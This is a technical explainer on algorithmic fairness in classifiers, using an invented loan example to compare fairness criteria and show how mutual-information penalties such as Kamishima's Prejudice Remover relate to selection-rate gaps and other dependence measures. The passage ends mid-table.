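# Mutual information as a penalty for unfair classifiers, and why fairness metrics disagree about how strong the penalty should be

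## Groups, decisions and the fairness metrics being compared

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new ones. Banks use classifiers to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and some courts use them to predict which defendants will reoffend. The predictions often differ between groups of people, such as men and women. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study how to measure and reduce these differences.

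Ordinary training searches for the classifier with the smallest prediction error. A developer who also wants fairness can add a penalty to that error that grows with mutual information, which measures how much information the predictions carry about a person's group. The regularisation strength λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) proposed an early method of this kind.

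The developer then has to pick λ. A higher value usually lowers the mutual information and somewhat reduces accuracy. But people who judge a classifier tend to look instead at approval rates, error rates and how often a positive decision turns out to be right. These may not all improve together, and one value of λ may not be best for all of them.

### Two hundred loan applicants

In this example, a lender has 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. The sensitive attribute A is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The true label Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. The classifier gives each applicant a score R, its estimate of the probability of repayment. The lender turns the score into a decision Ŷ by approving everyone above a threshold such as 0.5. The counts below are invented and assume that the lender knows Y for every applicant. Real lenders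 don't, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay.

| | Approved (Ŷ = 1) | Denied (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, would repay | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Group 1, would default | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Group 0, would repay | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Group 0, would default | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 0.60 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 0. Every other quantity here is computed from the same eight counts. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call measures like these "oblivious", since they depend only on how group, label and prediction occur together and ignore the applicants' other features and the inner workings of the classifier.

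| Quantity | Group 1 | Group 0 | Difference | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share approved) | 60/100 = 0.60 | 36/100 = 0.36 | 0.24 | Independence |
| True positive rate (share of repayers approved) | 48/60 = 0.80 | 24/40 = 0.60 | 0.20 | Separation |
| False positive rate (share of defaulters approved) | 12/40 = 0.30 | 12/60 = 0.20 | 0.10 | Separation |
| Precision (share of approvals that are correct) | 48/60 = 0.80 | 24/36 = 0.67 | 0.13 | Sufficiency |
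| Share of denials that are correct | 28/40 = 0.70 | 48/64 = 0.75 | −0.05 | Sufficiency |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are correct) | 76/100 = 0.76 | 72/100 = 0.72 | 0.04 | None of the three |

Here, "positive" means the good outcome, a loan. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) use the term differently in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*. They label failure on parole as the positive class because the assessment is meant to detect failure, so their false positives are people wrongly expected to fail.

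### What each criterion asks for

The criteria in the last column come from *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. In it, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that the dozens of published fairness definitions reduce to essentially three.

Independence, also known as demographic parity or statistical parity, holds when the decision does not depend on the group:

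P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

Independence requires that both groups get loans at the same rate, regardless of their labels. The usual metric is the difference in selection rates, which is 0.24 in the example. Another is the ratio of the rates, 0.36/0.60 = 0.60. Some authors connect a ratio of 0.8 with the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of disparate impact, and this lender would fall well short of it.

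Independence does not use Y, so it still means something where the labels are themselves a product of past discrimination. But ignoring Y is also its weakness. Suppose the lender approves another 24 people in group 0, all of them future defaulters. Both selection rates are now 0.60 and independence holds perfectly. Yet only 24 of the 60 people approved in group 0 will repay, and 40% of the people in that group who would have repaid are still refused. *Classification* gives a hiring example in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other, and the second group acquires a bad track record as a result. Hardt and colleagues also object that independence can rule out a perfect predictor. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 0, a gap of 0.20 in selection rates.

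Separation, or equalized odds, holds when the decision does not depend on the group among people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1

Separation requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, and that people who would default do too. Here the groups differ by 0.20 in true positive rate and 0.10 in false positive rate. To get one number, an analyst can take the larger gap (0.20) or the average (0.15). Equal opportunity considers only people who would repay, so the equal opportunity difference is 0.20. The matching requirement for people who would default is called predictive equality, as in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026).

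Perfect prediction always satisfies separation, so the criterion is compatible with the usual aim of training. It also draws attention to who is harmed by the classifier's mistakes. But separation measures those mistakes against the recorded outcomes Y, so equal error rates don't help much if those outcomes reflect existing injustice. *Classification* points out that this is just as much an objection to training on those outcomes.

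Sufficiency turns the condition around. It holds when the true label does not depend on the group among people with the same prediction:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = d, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = d, A = 0), for d = 0 and d = 1

Sufficiency requires that applicants who receive the same decision repay at the same rate in both groups. The example does not quite meet this requirement, since 80% of approved applicants in group 1 repay, against 67% in group 0. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that equal precision, which covers only approved applicants, is half of the criterion. The other half covers refused applicants, where the gap in the example is 0.05 in the opposite direction.

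Applied to the score, sufficiency is nearly the same as calibration by group, which means, for example, that in each group 70% of people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. Ordinary training often produces this anyway, so requiring sufficiency may change very little in practice. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model on census data from California, Texas and Florida and found its scores close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

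The best-known public argument about a classifier was between separation and sufficiency. Hertweck and Räz (2021) recount it in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, and found that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants had received higher risk predictions than white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, because separation and sufficiency conflict when the groups' base rates differ.

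Equality of accuracy falls outside the scheme, and *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) lists it under "other metrics". The lender's accuracy differs between the groups by only 0.04. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake alike, so the accuracy gap barely reflects that the lender turns away 16 of the 40 people in group 0 who would repay, twice the rate in group 1 (12 of 60). Berk and colleagues give much the same reason why the measure is little used. According to Monnier and colleagues, practitioners often accept differences between −0.2 and 0.2. By that convention, the same set of decisions fails on selection rates, is exactly at the limit for equal opportunity and passes easily on accuracy.

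If the score R satisfies independence or separation, then so does every decision made by applying one common threshold to it. But a decision can satisfy either criterion even if the score doesn't. For example, approval rates can be equal at a threshold of 0.5 and differ at 0.6. Sufficiency of the score doesn't guarantee sufficiency of the decision, because a score can be calibrated in both groups and still give decisions with unequal precision.

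### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Hiding A from the classifier can leave most of the gap between groups' predictions in place. Kamishima and colleagues describe an example from Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer, who analyzed the Adult dataset, a set of American census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men in the data and about 11% of the women have high incomes, a gap of 0.19. Calders and Verwer trained naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as unrelated to one another within each income class. The gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes was 0.34 with sex among the features and still 0.28 without it.

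Kamishima and colleagues attribute the widening to the tendency of classifiers to discard rare patterns. Women make up only about a third of the records, and high-earning women are rarer still. Their experiments suggest that the widening depends on the type of model. Their naive Bayes classifier had a gap of 0.332 with sex as a feature and 0.267 without it. Logistic regression, which weighs the features jointly, had a gap of 0.189, about the same as in the data, and dropping sex reduced it only to 0.184. Its accuracy also hardly changed, going from 0.851 to 0.850, because the remaining features contained nearly all the information about income that sex had provided.

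Hardt and colleagues use the term "redundant encodings" for features that reveal a person's group. Even weak features can do this in combination. A single website visit reveals very little about a person's sex, but a whole browsing history can reveal it fairly reliably, as Barocas and colleagues explain in *Classification*. In the Adult dataset, the candidates include marital status, occupation and weekly working hours. A developer could delete such columns, but would also lose useful information about income. A penalty on the predictions instead targets their dependence on the group, whichever features produce it.

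### Entropy and mutual information

To penalise dependence one has to measure it, and the standard measure starts from entropy. Entropy is the uncertainty in a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

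I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z) = Σ p(x, z) ln [ p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)) ]

The second form compares how often x and z occur together to how often they would if they were independent. Mutual information is symmetric and never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Here is the calculation for the lender. Overall, 96 of 200 applicants get a loan, so

H(Ŷ) = −0.48 ln 0.48 − 0.52 ln 0.52 = 0.6923

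Within group 1 the selection rate is 0.60, with an entropy of 0.6730. Within group 0 it is 0.36, with an entropy of 0.6534. The groups are the same size, so H(Ŷ | A) is the plain average, 0.6632, and

I(Ŷ; A) = 0.6923 − 0.6632 = 0.0291 nats

Mutual information is easier to interpret as how much the decision reveals about the applicant's group. An observer who knows nothing about an applicant gives each group a probability of 50%, an uncertainty of 0.693 nats. Learning that the applicant got a loan raises the probability of group 1 to 60/96, or 62.5%, and learning of a refusal lowers it to 40/104, or about 38.5%. On average the decision removes 0.0291 of the 0.693 nats, or about 4%. So a gap of 0.24 in selection rates, which most people would call large, corresponds to a rather small mutual information.

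Conditional mutual information repeats the calculation among people who share some third characteristic and then averages. For three variables the definition is

I(X; Z | W) = H(X | W) − H(X | Z, W)

When we condition on the label, the mutual information between decision and group is 0.0235 nats among the 100 applicants who would repay and 0.0065 nats among the 100 who would default. The average is I(Ŷ; A | Y) = 0.0150 nats. When we condition on the decision instead, the mutual information between label and group is I(Y; A | Ŷ) = 0.0060 nats.

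Independence holds exactly when I(Ŷ; A) = 0, separation when I(Ŷ; A | Y) = 0, and sufficiency when I(Y; A | Ŷ) = 0. Hertweck and Räz state the criteria this way for the score R and use the size of each quantity as a degree of unfairness, so a criterion can hold approximately as well as exactly. Monnier and colleagues take a similar approach to individual metrics. For equal opportunity, they keep only the part of I(Ŷ; A | Y) for positive labels, which is 0.0235 here. For equal accuracy, they use the mutual information between the group and whether the decision was correct, which is 0.0010 here. They also warn against reading too much into comparisons between raw values for different criteria, which don't share a common scale.

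### Loss, penalty and constraint

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error averaged or summed over the training cases. A common loss for scores is cross-entropy, which depends on each person's score R and label but not on their group. It adds −ln R for a person whose label is positive and −ln(1 − R) for a person whose label is negative. For example, an applicant who repays adds 0.105 to the loss if their score was 0.9 and 1.609 if it was 0.2.

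A penalty term brings it in. The training objective becomes

loss + λ × I(Ŷ; A)

and λ works as an exchange rate between error and dependence. Take two candidate classifiers, one with a loss of 0.50 and mutual information of 0.030, the other with a loss of 0.52 and mutual information of 0.005. The first is better by 0.02 in loss and worse by 0.025 nats in dependence. At λ = 0.8 they tie. Below that, training prefers the more accurate one, and above it, the fairer one.

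Instead of a penalty, a developer can use a hard constraint. The developer sets a limit in advance, such as mutual information of at most 0.005 nats or a selection-rate gap of at most 0.05, and looks for the most accurate classifier within it, rejecting any classifier that exceeds the limit no matter how accurate it is.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers too often use a penalty where they need a constraint. They point out that a developer can understand a limit of 0.05 on a gap immediately, but has to train the classifier and measure the result to learn what a penalty strength of λ = 3 does. A value that works on one problem may also fail on the next. In their example from outside fairness, a network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero, and finding an acceptable penalty strength by repeated halving took seven full trainings.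 They also worry about accountability, because a developer who must keep a fairness gap at zero can allow a small gap by lowering λ, and the change looks like routine tuning.

When the loss and the penalty are both convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, each constrained solution also minimises the loss plus the penalty at some penalty strength. Without convexity, such a strength may not exist. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is where sin x equals ε. If a penalty replaces the limit, the objective becomes cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1 it is at 0, where cos x is larger than the limit requires. No value of c gives the constrained solution. The objective that Kamishima and colleagues minimise isn't convex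 either, so someone who raises λ step by step could in principle see fairness jump past the level they wanted.

Some methods combine the two ideas. In a Lagrangian method, the developer sets the limit and the algorithm adjusts the penalty's strength during training, raising it while the classifier is over the limit and lowering it while the classifier is under.

Ramirez and colleagues limit their criticism to non-negotiable requirements, and allow that a penalty may be the better choice when fairness is one aim among several. Kamishima and colleagues and Monnier and colleagues both treat fairness this way. They run a sweep, training repeatedly with only the penalty strength changed, and record accuracy and fairness at each strength.

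## How mutual information compares with a gap in selection rates

For the lender with 200 applicants, the gap in selection rates was 0.24 and the mutual information was 0.0291 nats. The gap alone doesn't determine the mutual information, which also depends on the sizes of the groups and the overall share of people who get a positive decision.

### Mutual information as an average divergence

Let π be group 1's share of the population, p₁ and p₀ the two selection rates, and p the overall rate, so that p = πp₁ + (1 − π)p₀. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a selection rate a is from a reference rate b:

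D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

It is zero when a equals b and positive otherwise. The probability of being in a group and getting a loan is the group's share times its selection rate. Putting this into the definition of mutual information gives

I(Ŷ; A) = π D(p₁ ‖ p) + (1 − π) D(p₀ ‖ p)

So mutual information is the average divergence of the groups' selection rates from the overall rate, weighted by group size. For the lender, the divergences from the overall rate of 0.48 are 0.0289 for group 1 and 0.0293 for group 0, which average to the 0.0291 from before.

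Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both groups have exactly the overall rate, which is demographic parity. In *INFOFAIR*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021) use the same equivalence for several sensitive attributes at once by treating them, for example sex and race, as one combined attribute. An employer can hire men and women at equal rates, and two racial groups at equal rates, while hiring few men of one race and few women of the other. Zero mutual information between the hiring decision and the combined attribute rules this out.

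Many other measures are also zero only at parity. *f-FERM* (2023) places mutual information among the f-divergences, a large family of measures that share this property under mild conditions. These measures identify the same classifiers as perfectly fair but can rank imperfect ones differently.

### The approximation for small gaps

When a is close to b, the divergence is approximately (a − b)² / (2b(1 − b)). Let Δ be the gap p₁ − p₀. Group 1's rate is (1 − π)Δ above the overall rate and group 0's is πΔ below it. Substituting both,

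I(Ŷ; A) ≈ [π(1 − π)²Δ² + (1 − π)π²Δ²] / (2p(1 − p)) = π(1 − π)Δ² / (2p(1 − p))

For the lender, the approximation gives 0.25 × 0.0576 / 0.4992 = 0.0288, close to the exact 0.0291 even though the gap isn't very small. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) uses a similar approximation to turn a hard design problem into a quadratic one, which sometimes has a simple exact solution.

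Mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts it to about a quarter. The penalty's pressure to shrink the gap also weakens as the gap closes. With groups of equal size and an overall selection rate of 0.5, the formula reduces to Δ²/2, whose slope is Δ. A small reduction in the gap therefore lowers the penalty ten times as much when the gap is 0.20 as when it is 0.02.

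Suppose that every reduction of 0.01 in the gap raises the prediction loss by 0.001. Training then settles where the slope of the penalty, λΔ, equals 0.1, so the remaining gap is 0.1/λ. The gap is 0.10 at λ = 1 and 0.01 at λ = 10, and it never reaches zero. In this simple case, a penalty on the absolute gap would instead have no effect below λ = 0.1 and close the gap completely above it.

The factor π(1 − π) reduces the penalty for a gap when one group is small. It is 0.25 when the groups are equal in size and 0.0099 when one of them is 1% of the population, so the same gap contributes about 25 times less. This is partly reasonable, since fewer people are affected, but it also lets training leave a large gap for a small minority with very little increase in the penalty. Combining attributes makes this problem worse, because groups defined by sex, race and age together are smaller than groups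 defined by any one of them.

The last factor, p(1 − p), is in the denominator. It falls from 0.25 at an overall selection rate of 0.5 to 0.0475 at a rate of 0.05, so the same gap produces about five times as much mutual information at the lower rate.

### Two classifiers that the measures rank differently

In a population of two equally sized groups, one classifier might select 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, and another might select 9% of group 1 and 1% of group 0.

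| | 50/40 classifier | 9/1 classifier | Fairer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 0.10 | 0.08 | 9/1 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.80 | 0.11 | 50/40 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0051 | 0.0192 | 50/40 |
| Gap as a share of the largest possible | 0.11 | 0.80 | 50/40 |

The gap calls the 9/1 classifier slightly fairer. By mutual information it is almost four times worse, and its ratio of 0.11 is nowhere near the 0.8 of the "80 percent rule", which the 50/40 classifier just meets. (The approximation gives 0.0168 nats for the 9/1 classifier, about 12% too low, because the gap is large compared with the overall rate.)

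The last row follows a proposal in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015). A classifier that accepts few people can't have a large gap, so the paper divides the gap by the largest one possible at the same acceptance rate. If 5% of people are selected and the two groups are equal in size, the largest possible gap is 0.10, which occurs when everyone selected comes from one group. The 9/1 classifier's gap of 0.08 is 80% of that maximum.

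I don't think any of these rankings is simply the correct one.

With 100 people in each group, the 50/40 classifier selects ten more people from group 1 than from the other group, and the 9/1 classifier selects eight more, so the gap in selection rates is a sensible measure of how many people are affected. For scarce goods such as jobs or scholarships, the ninefold difference in a person's chances under the 9/1 classifier seems more important.

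Mutual information doesn't always agree with the ratio, however. It stays the same if positive and negative decisions are swapped, so a classifier that selects 99% of one group and 91% of the other has the same mutual information as the 9/1 classifier, 0.0192 nats. Yet its ratio of selection rates is 0.92, which is close to parity. And if the 9/1 classifier became ten times as selective, with rates of 0.9% and 0.1%, the ratio would still be 0.11 but the mutual information would fall to 0.0018 nats, well below that of the 50/40 classifier. When few people are selected, mutual information therefore gives more weight to a given difference in rates and less to a given ratio.

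The reason is that mutual information averages over decisions, and approvals are rare. Nine in ten people whom the 9/1 classifier approves belong to group 1, so an approval is strong evidence of a person's group, but a refusal, which 95% of people receive, is almost no evidence. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* avoids the averaging by limiting the dependence separately for each possible output. It measures this dependence as the chi-square divergence between the group shares among people with that output and the shares in the population. For the 9/1 classifier, the divergence is 0.64 for approvals and 0.002 for refusals. For the 50/40 classifier, both values are close to 0.01.

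### How large a gap a given value allows

A developer who has brought mutual information down to some value may want a guarantee about the gap. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, provides one. For yes-or-no decisions it states that D(a ‖ b) ≥ 2(a − b)². Applying it to both groups gives

I(Ŷ; A) ≥ 2π(1 − π)²Δ² + 2(1 − π)π²Δ² = 2π(1 − π)Δ²

and therefore

|Δ| ≤ √( I(Ŷ; A) / (2π(1 − π)) )

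When two groups are the same size, a mutual information of 0.001 nats means their selection rates differ by at most 0.045. If one group is 1% of the population, the gap can reach about 0.22 at the same mutual information.

Gaps that large can occur at this value. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, 100 of them from a minority, and approves 28% of the minority and 50% of everyone else. The gap is 0.22 and the mutual information is 0.00099 nats. Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact here because the overall approval rate is close to one half. The guarantee is still weak because the minority has so little weight in the mutual information. The inequality is less precise when selection is rare. For the 9/1 classifier, it allows a gap of 0.20, but the true gap is 0.08.

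Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, prove a similar bound because they want to publish a transformed version of the data, called a representation, from which nobody can build a very unfair classifier. Processing a representation can't add information about the group, so any decision based on it carries at most as much of that information as the representation does. They point out that this alone doesn't limit the gap, and they prove that mutual information is always at least some increasing function of the gap. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) reuses the result and notes that a limit on mutual information therefore limits this function, which must be inverted to get a limit on the gap itself.

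Gupta and colleagues derive a bound that is looser than the one above by a factor of two for small gaps, because they compare the gap with the whole absolute difference between the groups' distributions when half of it would be enough. For the 1% group at 0.001 nats, their bound allows a gap of about 0.45. Their extension to three or more groups depends on the share of the smallest group. If that share is 1%, the extension allows even a gap of 1, the largest possible, at 0.001 nats.

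*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* gives a bound on the covariance between any bounded function of the prediction and any bounded function of the group. After scaling by the functions' largest values, this covariance is at most √(2I). The bound covers every test that an auditor might run on a score, not just one threshold. It has no explicit term for group size, but the covariance between decision and group does depend on group size. That covariance is π(1 − π)Δ, which is only about 0.002 in absolute value for the bank's minority.

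### Dividing by entropy

Raw values in nats are hard to interpret, so some researchers divide them by an entropy to get a number between 0 and 1. *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (Steinberg, Reid and colleagues, 2020) divides by H(A), which gives the share of the uncertainty about a person's group that the prediction removes (about 4% for the lender). A value of 1 means that the prediction fully determines the group.

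Within a sweep, H(A) is constant because the people are the same throughout. Dividing the mutual information by it can't change which classifier looks fairest, and has the same effect on training as rescaling λ. But it can change comparisons between attributes. Suppose the bank's applicants are half men and half women, with selection rates 0.06 apart around an overall rate of one half. The mutual information with sex is then 0.0018 nats, compared with 0.00099 for the minority, so sex looks like the bigger problem. But H(A) is 0.693 for sex and only 0.056 for minority membership. Division gives 0.3% for sex and 1.8% for minority membership, which reverses the order and undoes much of the discount for small groups.

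Kamishima and colleagues instead divide by √(H(Ŷ)H(A)). They explain the result as the geometric mean of two shares. The first is the share of the uncertainty about the decision that knowing the group removes, and the second is the share of the uncertainty about the group that knowing the decision removes. H(Ŷ) differs between classifiers, so dividing by it can change how the classifiers in a sweep rank.

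A classifier that selects 60% of one group and 40% of the other has slightly more mutual information than the 9/1 classifier, 0.0201 nats against 0.0192. But the 9/1 classifier nearly always refuses, so its H(Ŷ) is only 0.199, compared with 0.693 for the 60/40 classifier. Normalising reverses the order, giving 0.052 for the 9/1 classifier and 0.029 for the 60/40. Anyone reporting "normalised mutual information" therefore needs to state which entropy they divided by.

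### Other measures of dependence

*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) lists mutual information with differences and ratios of selection rates as measures of the amount of discrimination, separate from statistical tests for its presence. Researchers have also built penalties from several other measures of dependence.

The simplest is the ordinary linear correlation, also called Pearson correlation. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, it is zero only at parity, and its square is exactly

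π(1 − π)Δ² / (p(1 − p))

which is twice the approximation for mutual information. A penalty on the squared correlation thus behaves much like a mutual information penalty with a doubled λ, as long as the gap is fairly small.

When the penalty applies to scores, mutual information can be high even if the correlation between score and group is zero. Suppose that everyone in group 1 has a score of 0.5, while half of group 0 has 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The average score is 0.5 in both groups, so the correlation is zero. But each person's group can be identified with certainty from their score, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two groups of equal size. A lender with a threshold of 0.7 would approve half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. Steinberg and colleagues raise the same concern about methods that match only average predictions, because these don't account for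 differences in how much scores vary within each group.

Rényi correlation, also called maximal correlation, avoids this problem because it is zero only under independence. It is the largest linear correlation that can be obtained by applying any function to each variable. In the example, a function that separates 0.5 from the other scores brings the correlation to 1. For variables with finitely many values, it can be computed exactly from a matrix of their joint probabilities. *Rényi Fair Inference* (Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues, 2019) uses its square as a penalty. With three or more groups, however, the correlation measures only the strongest pattern of dependence and misses any weaker ones.

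The chi-square measure adds all the patterns up. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, penalise this quantity and prove that it is never smaller than mutual information, so reducing it also limits mutual information. They also state that it is never smaller than the Rényi correlation and equals it for two groups, but the lemma should refer to the square of the correlation. For the lender, the chi-square measure is 0.058 and the Rényi correlation is 0.24, which is the square root of 0.058. A small chi-square value still forces a small correlation, though not as small as the lemma implies.

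Lowy and colleagues also bound how far any group's selection rate can be from the overall rate, by dividing the square root of their measure by the smallest group's share. This bound can be too loose to be useful when a group is small, although they write that the looseness of several related bounds is not a practical concern. For the bank's 1% minority, the bound is above 4, even though the difference can never exceed 1.

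The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, measures how much people with similar predictions tend to belong to the same group. A function called a kernel defines what counts as similar. Baharlouei and colleagues object that HSIC can be zero despite strong dependence, and that it has no natural scale. The first objection holds only for some kernels. A linear kernel turns HSIC into a squared covariance, which misses the dependence in the example with equal average scores, while a Gaussian kernel detects it. Baharlouei and colleagues accept that suitable kernels solve this problem but warn about the amount of computation they require.

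Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, a paper from December 2025, compare the groups' prediction distributions by something like the angle between them. If the distributions are f and g, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is

−ln [ (∫fg)² / (∫f² ∫g²) ]

It is zero only when f and g are identical, so it also detects differences that don't show up in averages. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the average similarity of predictions within each group and between the groups. The formula doesn't include the groups' shares of the population, so a 1% minority counts as much as a majority, although an estimate based on few people is noisier.

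The table shows these measures for the decisions of the two earlier classifiers. HSIC uses a linear kernel, and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence uses the exact probabilities.

| Measure | 50/40 classifier | 9/1 classifier | Weight of a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.0051 | 0.0192 | Low |
| Squared correlation, squared Rényi correlation, chi-square | 0.0101 | 0.0337 | Low |
| HSIC | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | Very low |
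| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 0.0392 | 0.0078 | Full |

The 9/1 classifier is fairer by HSIC and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, as it is by the gap in selection rates. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence differs fivefold between the two classifiers, because at very low selection rates both distributions consist almost entirely of refusals and the angle between them is small. A developer who switches from mutual information to the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence therefore gives more weight to small groups and less to rare approvals.

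Liu and colleagues support their penalty partly with a proof that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between two Gaussian distributions is never larger than the KL divergence, and they describe the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence as the tighter measure. The proof doesn't show that it makes a better penalty. Half the KL divergence is also never larger than the KL divergence, and a low value of the smaller quantity doesn't guarantee a low value of the larger one.

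Their experiments are more informative. They trained neural networks with each penalty, including mutual information, and averaged the results over ten runs. When the networks predicted income on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, the mutual information penalty cut the selection-rate gap from 16.5 percentage points to 0.7, with an accuracy of 81.8%. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty left a gap of 2.4 points, with an accuracy of 83.3%. On COMPAS with race, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty had the smaller gap (1.8 points against 5.6) and the lower accuracy (65.6% against 67.2%). Across Adult, COMPAS and a newer census dataset, each tested with sex and with race, the penalty that left the smaller gap had the lower accuracy in all six cases. These differences could come from the strength of the penalties as much as from the choice of measure. The paper's trade-off curves are a fairer comparison because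 they vary the strength, and they show that the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty gave the smallest gap at most levels of accuracy.

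## Adding mutual information to the training loss

The Prejudice Remover of Kamishima and colleagues adds a mutual information penalty to logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability. Later methods use different models and compute the penalty differently, but they still minimise prediction error and mutual information together.

### What the Prejudice Remover minimises

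Kamishima and colleagues use "prejudice" for statistical dependence on the sensitive attribute. Direct prejudice means the model uses the attribute itself. Indirect prejudice means the predictions depend on the group, whichever features cause this. Latent prejudice means the other features depend on the group, even if the predictions don't. The Prejudice Remover targets indirect prejudice, which it measures with the "prejudice index" (PI), the mutual information between prediction and group, computed from the model's probabilities on the training data. A person with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an approval and 0.3 of a refusal. The index therefore changes smoothly as the model changes, whereas a count of approvals would jump whenever somebody crossed the threshold.

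The penalty doesn't address unfairness in the data. If a bank has rejected people who deserved loans, the training labels are wrong. Kamishima and colleagues regard this as a separate problem that is hard to detect without some cases that were labelled fairly.

For n people, the training objective is

−Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ) + λ n PI + (c/2) Σ ‖wₐ‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, summed over people. The last is an L2 term, a standard penalty on large weights that discourages the model from fitting accidents of the training data. The paper writes η for the fairness strength λ, and λ for the L2 weight c. Since both the loss and the fairness penalty grow with the number of people, dividing by n gives the average loss plus λ times the mutual information. (The paper's final formula for logistic regression omits the minus sign before the first term. This must be a misprint, because minimising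 that version would reward bad predictions.)

Each group has its own weight vector wₐ, so a person's score is

R = σ(x · wₐ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The weighted sum t is the log-odds of the score, ln[R/(1 − R)]. Because the weights differ by group, two people with identical features can get different scores, and the lender has to know each applicant's group to make a prediction. To reduce indirect prejudice, the method introduces what the paper defines as direct prejudice, so it won't be acceptable where the law forbids a lender from using the attribute.

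### Replacing probabilities with averages

To calculate the index, the method needs each group's overall probability of a positive prediction. Strictly, this means averaging the model's output over every possible combination of features, weighted by how common each is in the group. Kamishima and colleagues avoid this heavy computation by averaging the scores of the people in the training data. Let qₐ be the average score in group a and q the average over everyone. The penalty n PI becomes

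Σ [ Rᵢ ln(qₐ/q) + (1 − Rᵢ) ln((1 − qₐ)/(1 − q)) ]

with qₐ taken from the group of person i.

To save computation, an earlier version of the method approximated a group's average score with the score of an imaginary person who had the group's average features. The approximation was poor. For example, if the two people in a group have log-odds of −4 and 2, their scores are 0.02 and 0.88, which average 0.45. A person with their average features would have log-odds of −1 and a score of 0.27.

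The whole procedure is short:

```
input: features x (including a constant 1), labels y, groups a,
       fairness strength λ, L2 weight c

for each group a:
    w[a] = weights of ordinary logistic regression trained on group a

repeat until the objective stops falling:
    for each person i:  R[i] = sigmoid(x[i] · w[a[i]])
    for each group a:   q[a] = average of R over group a
    q_all = average of R over everyone

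    loss    = −sum( y[i] ln R[i] + (1 − y[i]) ln(1 − R[i]) )
    penalty = sum( R[i] ln(q[a[i]] / q_all)
                   + (1 − R[i]) ln((1 − q[a[i]]) / (1 − q_all)) )
    objective = loss + λ · penalty + (c/2) · sum of squared weights

    change all weights by one conjugate gradient step
```

Conjugate gradient is a standard method that computes each change to the weights from the slope of the objective and the directions of its earlier steps.

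### The penalty for six people

Suppose there are three applicants in each group. The average score is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0, so the overall average is 0.5. In group 1, the logarithm is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 for an approval and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.511 for a refusal. In group 0, these values are swapped. Ana, who is in group 1 and has a score of 0.9, contributes 0.9 × 0.336 − 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.252.

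| Applicant | Group | Label | Score | Contribution to penalty | Push from loss | Push from penalty at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
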